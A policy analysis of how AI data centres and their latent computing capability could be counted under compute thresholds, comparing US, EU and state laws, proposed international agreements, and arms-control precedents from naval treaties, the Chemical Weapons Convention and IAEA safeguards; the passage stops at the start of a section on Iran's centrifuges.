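# Assessing what an AI data centre could be upgraded to do, and setting compute rules by it

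## Data centres, compute thresholds and the meaning of latent capability

An AI data centre is an industrial building that houses, powers and cools large numbers of computer chips, which companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The computing power these chips supply is usually called compute. Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have both written rules that take effect once a developer or a facility passes a stated amount of compute, and researchers have proposed international agreements that would forbid the largest training runs. Anyone writing such a rule must decide whether to count a facility's *latent capability*, meaning what it could do within a stated time after its owner upgrades it or puts it to another use. For example, a building with 10,000 chips today may have the power and floor space for 20,000, and chips used to answer customers'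 questions this week might be used to train a new model next week. Counting latent capability changes which buildings fall under the rule and how much warning a regulator gets.

### Inside an AI data centre

The smallest working unit of a data centre is the server. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data centre industry, compares it to a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. An ordinary server relies on a general-purpose processor, to which an AI server adds several AI chips. These are processors designed mainly for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Nvidia's DGX H100 server, for instance, holds eight H100 chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Technicians stack servers in racks, and each rack has a unit that distributes power and a switch that connects its servers to the rest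 of the network.

The links between chips are called the *interconnect*, and engineers rate them by how much data they carry per second. Fast links let a set of chips work on one job as a *cluster*, and slow links prevent this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore lists interconnect limits as one reason to conclude that certain chips could not be taking part in a large training run. One data centre may hold several clusters, so an inspector's count of data centres can differ from a count of clusters.

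The rest of the building supplies the racks with power and cooling. Electricity comes from the grid or from on-site generators, usually at high voltage, and a large data centre has its own substation to lower the voltage. Batteries cover the first minutes of a power cut, then diesel generators take over. The chips give off a lot of heat, which air or water carries to chillers or cooling towers. Pilz and Heim estimate that the computer hardware uses 70–90% of the electricity and the cooling system 10–30%.

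Those shares affect any estimate of how many chips a building can hold. A typical new data centre in 2023 had a capacity of about 20 megawatts (MW), which Pilz and Heim estimate could host about 16,000 H100s. They divide the full 20 MW by the power draw of a DGX server, a calculation they call simplified. If 10–30% of the power is set aside for cooling, the same building holds between 11,000 and 14,000. Chips, power, cooling or links can each be the limiting factor, so the *current configuration* of a facility means all four as installed and working on the day of assessment, excluding any chips delivered but not yet installed.

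### Training and inference

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, by running enormous amounts of data through it. Inference means running the finished model, which happens every time a chatbot answers.

Training and inference load a data centre in different ways. A training run uses a large amount of compute over a limited period inside one closed system, usually a supercomputer, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues). Inference comes in small, separate requests, and each copy of the model can run on its own machines. One copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). By one estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations, a trillion times the 3 × 10¹¹ needed for one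 inference.

But popular models answer so many requests that inference takes more computation in total than training. Sastry and colleagues cite company estimates that inference made up 60% of the energy Google spent on machine learning in 2019–2021 and about 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. These figures are old and self-reported. The line between training and inference has also become less sharp, because some newer training methods rely heavily on inference-style computation (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Still, if the actual shares are close to these, most AI chips at any moment are not being used for training, and a rule that covers only training in progress would miss them.

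### Why regulators count compute

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Regulators have focused on chips largely for practical reasons. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or a published algorithm and send it abroad, whereas a chip is a physical object that sits in one place and can be used by only one owner at a time. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as detectable, because large clusters need conspicuous buildings and dozens of megawatts; excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it; and quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, similarly bases its limits on the number of operations because that number is relatively easy to define and measure.

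The chips also come from only a few firms. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces roughly 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Further up the supply chain, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). A government that wants to track new chips from the factory therefore has few factories to monitor.

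Chips already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located facilities that house only about 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a determined government could do better. Even so, no one has yet counted all the chips, though a regulator could in principle.

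Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but training compute is only a rough proxy for risk. Pistillo and colleagues would treat a compute threshold as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

### Two kinds of threshold

A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. It can be set in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic operations a job takes, or in FLOP/s, the number a machine can do each second. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed.

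The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The United States for a time had thresholds for both total training compute and computing speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required them to report any cluster in a single data centre that had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second.

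One relation connects the two:

total compute = number of chips × rate per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical rate that a real job achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Analysts often express the theoretical rate of other chips in *H100-equivalents*, where one H100 does about 990 trillion (9.9 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (sixteen binary digits per number).

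Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Its theoretical rate is 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, of which the job gets 3.96 × 10¹⁸. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster does about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day and reaches 10²⁵ in about 29 days. The same arithmetic covers smaller and larger clusters:

| H100s | Theoretical rate (FLOP/s) | Power for the servers | FLOP per day at 40% utilisation | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
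|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 MW | 3.4 × 10²² | 292 | 2,920 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | 13 MW | 3.4 × 10²³ | 29 | 292 |
| 100,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 128 MW | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 29 |

The bottom row is just below the American order's reporting limit, which is about 101,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that limit would have needed 29 days to train a model up to the order's other limit of 10²⁶ operations.

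Several of these numbers are less precise than they look. Chips calculate faster at lower precision, so a job that uses eight digits instead of sixteen can do more operations in a day. The European Commission (2025), in its guidance on estimating training compute, has developers count every operation equally whatever its precision, and accepts estimates within a margin of 30%. A declared 10²⁵ could therefore stand for anything from 20 to 38 days of work on the 10,000-chip cluster. Developers may also leave out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. An inspector who measured the chips' activity would then get a higher total than the developer declared, even if both were honest.

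The two kinds of threshold leave different gaps. A limit on total compute applies to a training run, so a facility that has never trained anything is nowhere near it, however large the facility is. A limit on the rate applies to the machines even when they are idle, but an owner of 1,000 chips can stay far below a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and still complete 10²⁵ FLOP in less than ten months. A rate limit does reflect what a cluster could do, but unless the rule specifies otherwise, it covers only the chips already installed, not those that could be added in the empty half of the hall.

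### What a facility could become

An assessor needs two more terms to quantify latent capability. *Surge capacity* is the computing rate, in FLOP/s, that a facility could reach within a stated number of days. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses *breakout time* to mean how long an actor would need to carry out a prohibited AI activity. For a limit on training, breakout time runs from the decision to break the limit until the actor has used the prohibited amount of compute.

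Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A site has 10,000 H100s, all running inference, and power and cooling for 10,000 more. Its owner could switch the existing chips to training in ten days, or install the additional 10,000 in sixty. The current configuration has a rate of 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Surge capacity is still no higher than that at thirty days, but doubles to about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at sixty, so any figure for surge capacity needs to specify the number of days.

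If the owner switches the existing chips at once, the breakout time is 39 days (10 plus 29). Waiting for the new chips before starting would take 75 days (60 plus 15), so the upgrade does not help an owner who wants to break out as fast as possible. If the forbidden amount is raised to 10²⁶ FLOP, waiting is faster, at 206 days against 302 with the existing chips, and an owner who starts at once and adds chips during the run would finish sooner than either. How much the spare hall matters therefore depends on the limit. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time available to respond to a breakout shrinks as compute grows.

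Latent capability comes in three forms, and the example contains two of them. In one, the owner fills the empty racks with new equipment. This leaves traces because someone has to supply, deliver and install the chips.

A data centre can also switch to a different use without new equipment. A cluster that serves a chatbot one week could start training a model the next. The number of chips and the building stay the same, so an outside observer may notice nothing. It is uncertain how much of the world's inference capacity could make this switch. That depends on the interconnect, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question whether chips optimised for inference are viable for training at all.

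Owners can also link several sites. Under a limit of 10,000 chips per facility, three sites with 4,000 chips each all comply, but linked for one job they form a cluster of 12,000. Developers normally keep a cluster in one place because communication over distance reduces efficiency. Sastry and colleagues warn that large training runs would become harder to detect if training across many data centres became more practical. The American order required a cluster to be in a single data centre, so it would not have covered such a group of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, by contrast, hold that all combinations of chips above the threshold need monitoring.

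Their starting principle is that wherever enough capacity exists to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. "Exists" could mean that the chips are running today, or that the owner could have them running in sixty days. A third approach would consider what the chips are actually doing rather than their capacity. The central question in assessing a data centre is which of these a rule should count, and it has to be answered first because the answer determines what an assessor must find out.

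If an assessment covers only a data centre's current configuration, counting the working equipment is almost enough. If it includes latent capability, the assessor takes an inventory of the site and its room to grow, then estimates how long each upgrade, conversion or link between sites would take. The assessor uses the inventory and these times to work out the surge capacity, and then the breakout time. Only then can a regulator set a threshold low enough to leave time to respond after the first sign of a violation. The last step is verification, in which inspectors have to confirm that the building still matches the original inventory.

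## What existing laws and proposed agreements count

Few legal texts distinguish between installed equipment, potential and actual use, and some also count equipment that an owner only plans to install. The same text may cover machines in one clause and models in another, and a single word such as "possess" or "plan" can decide whether a half-empty building falls under the rule. Current American and European laws on large AI models count the compute used in training. The revoked Executive Order 14110 also counted computing clusters, and its definition of a cluster is still a useful starting point.

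### The American order and its unfinished successor

Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), had one test for models and another for clusters. Under the model test, companies that were developing a large model, or showed an intent to, had to report planned and ongoing training. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

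The cluster test applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a single-site cluster above the order's limits on link speed and computing rate. The order defined the rate limit, 10²⁰ operations per second, as a "theoretical maximum" capacity "for training AI". The owner had to report the cluster's location and computing power. Because the test used the theoretical maximum, it did not matter how heavily the chips were used or for what. A cluster that only answered chatbot questions was still reportable if it could have trained a model. The order therefore covered one form of latent capability, a change of use, but it did not count empty racks. The words "acquire" and "develop" did cover a cluster under construction, though the order did not specify when a plan to build became reportable.

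A separate clause covered cloud companies that rent computers to foreign customers. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the clause applied to a customer's model only if its training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the 10²⁰ threshold. A rented cluster of 90,000 H100s would have stayed below the 10²⁰ threshold at 16-bit precision, although it could do 10²⁶ operations in about 32 days at 40% utilisation.

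In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have notified the bureau of any cluster above the threshold that they were acquiring or planned to acquire within six months of the notice's due date. The bureau also dropped the condition that the machines stand in a single data centre, so linked sites could count as one cluster. It raised the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which excluded some slower clusters. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds at the time.

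A rule that counts planned expansion covers less than one that counts what a data centre could be upgraded to do. Suppose a company has 90,000 H100s and room for 30,000 more, which it could install in sixty days. On 15 April it has no plan to expand and nothing to report. On 20 April it decides to expand, and by 19 June it has 120,000 chips running. Its next notice is not due until 15 July, 26 days later. In that time the enlarged cluster could do about 1.07 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, enough to finish a training run above the rule's model threshold before the government heard of the run or the added chips.

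*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not finalised in November 2024. Trump revoked the order it was based on two months later, and no final rule appears to have followed.

### How number precision moves the line

The order set a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second but did not specify a number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The notes to a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* use the 8-bit rate. The treaty's *Article V Chip Consolidation* gives 7.3 days as the time sixteen H100s take to do 10²² operations at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, which comes to 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip at full speed.

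Two other conventions matter as much. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and an engineer can call this one operation or two. Chip makers also advertise a rate "with sparsity", which is twice as high because the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The same limit then corresponds to very different clusters:

| How the owner counts | H100s needed for 10²⁰ operations per second |
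|---|---|
| 16-bit, multiply-and-add as one operation | 202,000 |
| 16-bit, multiply-and-add as two operations | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, multiply-and-add as two operations | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, multiply-and-add as two operations, with sparsity | 25,300 |

The bureau's 2024 proposal excluded sparsity and counted a multiply-and-add as two operations. It left the number format open, so an owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued either way about whether the rule applied.

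Export controls already use a unit that avoids the problem. *Total processing performance* (TPP) is a chip's rate in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits. At 8 bits the rate doubles and the length halves, so the score stays about the same. If the order had set its limit at 1.6 billion TPP, the limit would have been about 101,000 H100s at either precision.

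Totals for training runs raise the same difficulty. As the previous section explained, the European Commission has developers count every operation equally, so a developer who trains at lower precision reaches the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP sooner. A cluster of 10,000 H100s that needs 29 days to reach it at 16 bits would need about 15 at 8 bits, if utilisation held steady. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has developers count a run both in 16-bit equivalents and in the format they actually used, and takes the higher total. A run of 8 × 10²³ operations on 32-bit numbers counts as 1.6 × 10²⁴ if each operation equals two 16-bit ones, while the operations in an 8-bit run are counted without conversion. Developers therefore cannot lower their total by choosing a different format, though the rule overstates the work done in an 8-bit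 run by treating each 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one.

### Laws that count training

The European Union's AI Act has no test for data centres. Its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the cumulative compute used to train one model, and the resulting duties, which have applied since August 2025, fall on the company that provides the model. That company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. Planned training can therefore trigger the duty, but a large cluster can finish the training before the two weeks are up. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s do 10²⁵ operations in three days, so a provider could decide on such a run, complete it and still notify the Commission on time.

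California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It covers developers who have trained or started training a model above that threshold. It counts the compute they intend to use as well as the compute already used, so the law can apply from the first day of a training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

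None of the three thresholds depends on who owns the chips or how many there are. A cloud company with 200,000 chips that run other firms' models has no duty under these thresholds, because it has trained nothing. A developer who splits one training run across five buildings doesn't lower its total, because the operations in all five are added together.

### Chips, shipments and megawatts

American export controls count computing power directly, but chip by chip. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists total processing performance (TPP) thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. The rules use these together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to catch small chips that a buyer could combine to match one large chip. An H100 is far above all three TPP thresholds.

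Since 15 January 2026, officials have reviewed some exports to China and Macau case by case rather than presuming refusal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. The exporter must also certify that shipments of the product to China and Macau will be at most half of those to American customers. These conditions limit the speed of each chip and the flow of chips to a country, but not how many are installed in one building. A buyer with licences for 101,000 H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, could build a cluster that reaches the old American reporting threshold.

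Licensing officials do see the size of each shipment, because applicants must state the aggregated TPP of each item, according to the August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. For 10,000 H200s, that would be about 158 million. The regulations also restrict chips bound for a "supercomputer", which they define by the theoretical computing speed of a whole system within a set volume of space. This control is the closest the export rules come to counting a facility's total computing power.

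The Commerce Department considered going further in a February 2026 draft that would have tied licences to planned computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* says the draft included a tier for modest shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department withdrew it in March, while it was still at an early stage, so it shows little more than what officials were willing to discuss. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a broader set of export controls. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to a law firm's note, Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). However, BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that the formal repeal was still on the government's list of pending rules.

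A July 2025 US order on data centre permits, published in the Federal Register (2025), defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new electrical load for AI. At the power draw of a DGX server, 100 MW could run about 78,000 H100s if none of it went to cooling. The definition treats training and inference alike and doesn't require any chips to be in place, so a facility can count before it is built. The order concerns construction permits and sets no safety limit, but it shows that a legal definition can be based on planned power.

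### Proposed agreements

The two most recent proposals start from the chips, and both would put almost all of them under inspection. *An International Agreement* comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires prior approval for runs above 10²². It sets a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. The draft also defines a *covered chip cluster*, which must be kept in a monitored facility however its owner uses it.

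The MIRI draft covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold about 6,300 times lower than the American order's at 16-bit precision. Chips count together if they share a location, if the links between servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner networks them to work on one job. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas the American order required both a shared location and fast links. The draft therefore covers linked sites that work together, which the order did not. It describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

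Under Article II of the treaty text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only computing rate determines whether a cluster is covered. The later draft agreement of November 2025 adds a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of sixteen H100s. An H200 has the same computing rate as an H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster of ten H200s is covered by the agreement but not by the treaty text. The memory threshold is meant to prevent illicit training spread over several small sets of chips.

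Both versions count hardware designed for other purposes as an "AI chip" if it can be "effectively" repurposed. The notes to the agreement concede that no clear boundary separates AI chips from others. They require monitoring of any chips that exceed the threshold and could be configured to train or run AI, and the examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer. This is the broadest treatment of repurposing in any of these texts, but also the least settled, because the precise definition of an AI chip is left to an annex that has not been written. Without that definition, an inspector could not tell whether the agreement covers a cluster of older graphics cards used to render films.

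The agreement's definition of "AI hardware" includes power supplies, cooling and networking equipment, but whether a cluster is covered depends only on its chips. A hall with power for 50,000 chips but only ten installed is therefore below the threshold. The agreement deals with growth by tracking newly made chips, so an owner should not be able to fill the hall without the inspectors knowing. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* allows small sets of chips to stay outside monitored sites, as long as nobody combines or networks them into a covered cluster or moves them around to defeat monitoring.

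Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes a similar approach with fewer definitions. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan. At that rate, the governments would miss about 300,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. If each were as fast as an H100, those chips would be enough for three clusters at the American order's old threshold. Plan A mainly regulates specialised AI chips and leaves consumer hardware alone, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains, so its coverage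 depends more on the type of chip than MIRI's does.

### Which forms of latent capability current law misses

In the table below, the last three columns show whether each text reaches a form of latent capability before any large training run begins.

| Text | Status in October 2026 | What it counts | Line | Room for more chips | Chips now on inference | Linked sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
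| Executive Order 14110, cluster test | Revoked January 2025 | Theoretical rate of a cluster in one data centre | 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 100 Gbit/s | Only chips on the way | Yes | No |
| Commerce proposal of 2024, cluster test | No final rule | The same for one or more sites, and plans for the next six months | 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 300 Gbit/s | Only if planned | Yes | Yes, with fast links |
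| EU AI Act | In force | Training compute of a model | 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Training compute of a model, used or intended | 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Training compute of a model | 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No | No |
| US chip export rules | In force | Speed of each chip, size of shipments | TPP of 21,000 for case-by-case review (China and Macau) | Only through supply | No | No |
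| MIRI draft agreement | Proposal | Chips by rate or memory, and training | 16 H100-equivalents; 10²⁴ FLOP | Only through supply | Yes | Yes |
| Plan A | Proposal | AI chips, and their use | All chips that the two governments can locate | Only through supply | Yes | Yes |

The three laws on AI models miss every form of latent capability, but the gap is least serious for linked sites. The laws count all the compute used in a training run, wherever it takes place, so an owner cannot lower the total by splitting the run across sites. However, they provide no way to tell before a run starts that the sites could work together.

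Chips used for inference are probably the largest gap by volume. If inference takes up most of the world's AI chips, as the company figures in the previous section suggest, then most of the computing power that could go into a prohibited run is in clusters that these laws do not count. American regulators had closed this gap with the 2023 order, which required owners to report a large cluster whatever it was doing, but the order's revocation removed that duty without replacing it. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and little is lost if it applies only once training starts. If a ban on large runs applied that late, regulators would lose most of their warning that a prohibited run was coming.

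Room for more chips is the one kind of upgrade potential that no text counts directly. The revoked order and the 2024 proposal covered chips that the owner was already buying or planned to buy, and MIRI and Plan A rely on monitoring the chip supply. If a shipment goes unnoticed, or the owner already has chips in a warehouse, none of these definitions would identify the building that could hold them. Only the 2025 permit order measures a site by the power it will have, and it was not written to limit anything.

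## How arms control treaties dealt with convertible ships, factories and launchers

Governments made rules for convertible equipment long before anyone proposed limits on compute. A navy could put guns on a passenger liner, a chemical plant could switch from a civilian product to a weapon, and a missile with one warhead might have room for three. Negotiators had to decide whether to regulate such equipment by what it was, what it could become or how its owner used it. They chose differently for ships, chemical plants, nuclear material and missiles, with varying success.

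### Merchant ships and submarine tenders

The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers. Replacement capital ships could total 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, and 315,000 tons for Japan. A navy at its limit could still gain strength by arming merchant ships in a crisis.

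Merchant ships did not count towards any tonnage limit in the Washington Naval Treaty, but Article XIV, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), banned peacetime preparations to install "warlike armaments" on them, except for stiffening decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches in calibre. A liner with 6-inch guns could patrol or escort a convoy but could not fight a battleship, because capital ships could carry 16-inch guns. The treaty allowed merchant ships to be converted quickly into weak warships and tried to keep any more dangerous conversion slow.

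Its rules for surplus warships were much stricter. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the owner had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, torpedoes, rangefinders and radio, along with either the main engines or the side armour and conning tower. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink or break up most of these ships, and Article XIII barred turning any of them back into a warship. Article IX allowed each power to rebuild two of its surplus capital ships as aircraft carriers. The United States used this exception to finish two battlecruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

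Article XIV applied only to merchant ships, not to navies' own support ships. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 exempted support ships from its tonnage limits only if they lacked certain features, among them armour, a speed above 20 knots and equipment for aircraft to land on. Japan worked around these rules in the 1930s by building the submarine tenders *Taigei*, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki* so that shipyards could later turn them into aircraft carriers. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936, and all three ships became carriers between 1940 and 1942. By 1939 no treaty forbade Japan to prepare merchant ships for conversion, and that year work began on two large liners that its navy subsidised and completed as the carriers *Junyo* and *Hiyo*.

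Britain used the 6-inch exception. The navy took over the liner *Rawalpindi* in late August 1939, fitted eight old 6-inch guns and had the ship on patrol by October. German battleships sank it in November. The larger Japanese conversions were far slower. Planners expected the work on *Taigei* to take about three months, but it lasted from December 1941 to November 1942, partly because the yard replaced the engines and partly because an American bomb hit the ship in dock.

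The treaty did not provide for inspections, which might not have helped much anyway, because *Taigei* really was a submarine tender until its conversion began. The hull's design did give evidence of the owner's intentions. A data centre's design can also allow for a later upgrade, for example by including a substation much larger than the installed chips need, although a company might build such a substation simply because it expects more customers.

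### Chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, obliges its members to destroy their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The treaty text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts a plant as a weapons plant on its history alone, even if it has stood idle for decades. The definition covers any equipment designed, built or used since 1 January 1946 for the final stage of making the listed agents or for filling weapons with them, and the building around it. It excludes plants with a production capacity below one tonne.

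The convention defines production capacity as the quantity of a chemical a plant could make in a year. If test runs have shown the plant's maximum output, that figure is its capacity. Otherwise, the owner calculates capacity from the design. A plant that made 50 tonnes last year but could make 200 therefore has a capacity of 200 tonnes. The calculation assumes the process the plant uses, or the planned process if the plant is not yet running, and leaves out what the owner could make after installing more reactors. The American order's "theoretical maximum" for a computing cluster likewise left out empty racks.

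A member could also ask to keep a weapons plant for civilian use, though only in "exceptional cases of compelling need". Article V required the converted plant to be no more capable of returning to weapons production than any other plant in peaceful use that does not handle the most restricted chemicals. The owner therefore had to remove any advantage for weapons production left over from the plant's past, but did not have to make reconversion impossible, which would have been hard to achieve with any chemical plant.

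The treaty's Verification Annex requires the owner to destroy all specialised equipment and remove every feature of the buildings that distinguishes them from ordinary industrial ones. The conversion request must explain how these steps will prevent a "standby" capability to make weapons. After conversion, the owner may not produce, process or consume chemicals on the treaty's two most restrictive lists, and needs special permission to make other highly toxic ones.

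Under the annex, if a state temporarily used a plant to destroy weapons, reactivating it for weapons production had to take at least as long as reactivating a plant that was closed and under maintenance. To close a plant, the owner disconnected the production equipment, fitted blind flanges (solid plates that seal off a pipe) and cut the road and rail links for heavy transport. Maintenance could not include replacing process equipment. The annex compares one plant with another instead of setting a number of days, so inspectors don't have to estimate a reactivation time that the owner would dispute.

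Before destruction or conversion, inspectors could visit each chemical weapons plant up to four times a year with 48 hours' notice. The OPCW chose which plants to inspect so that owners could not predict a visit. For ten years after a conversion, inspectors have unimpeded access at any time, and the state must report every year on what the plant does. The OPCW's Executive Council then decides what monitoring should continue.

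According to OPCW (2024), 14 states had declared 97 weapons plants by the end of 2023, and the organisation had certified 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted. An undated page from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, puts the number of converted plants still under monitoring at seven. In 2023 the organisation had to drop four planned inspections of converted plants in Libya and Iraq because of the security situation, even though it had an agreed right of access.

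The worst problems concerned plants that a state had not declared. Syria amended its original declaration 19 times between 2014 and the end of 2023, adding a production plant and four research facilities. Of the 24 questions that the OPCW raised about Syria's declarations, 20 were still open. Inspectors cannot apply a conversion rule, however strict, to a plant they don't know about, and the same would be true of an undeclared data centre.

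### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It measures convertibility by *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during manufacture.

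Conversion time determines how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. The IAEA's 2001 edition lists the resulting *timeliness goals*, which apply where the agency has not concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
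| The same materials in pure compounds, fresh fuel or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

In setting its conversion times, the agency assumes that a violator already has the necessary factories, has tested its processes with substitute materials and has built all the other parts of the bomb. It does so deliberately, on the premise that nobody can rule out such a capability, whatever is known about the particular state. Inspectors therefore need not judge a government's intentions, or prove that a secret workshop exists, before deciding how often to visit.

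The assumptions are less cautious for metal, where the goal of one month is three to four times the conversion time. If inspectors came exactly every 30 days and a state diverted metal on a random day, they would arrive within ten days of the diversion in only one case out of three. A state that started just after a visit could finish the parts well before the next one, though it would still need time to transport the material and assemble the bomb, which conversion time leaves out. The goals gave inspectors a workable schedule, but for the most dangerous material they did not guarantee a warning before the parts were ready.

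Inspectors may miss a diversion even when they visit. The 2001 edition lists two detection probabilities for checks of material accounts, 90% and 20%, depending on how much assurance the agency wants. It also distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity in a short time, from a protracted one, in which it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. An owner of AI chips could likewise move a few servers at a time, so inspectors would need to compare their counts over months as well as look for sudden losses.

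Since then the agency has moved towards a plan for each state. Its analysts work out every plausible route to a significant quantity, again without judging intent, and adjust the inspections to fit. States must also report equipment before it can be misused, by providing preliminary information on a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it and an updated design description whenever they plan a relevant modification. Each facility has an *essential equipment list* of the items that affect what the facility can do. None of the laws on AI models in the previous section requires anything like this for a data centre.

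### Iran's stored centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited how quickly a whole country could produce the material for a bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes, could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. They wanted to raise this breakout time to at least a year for ten years. Breakout time did not include the time needed to build the bomb itself.

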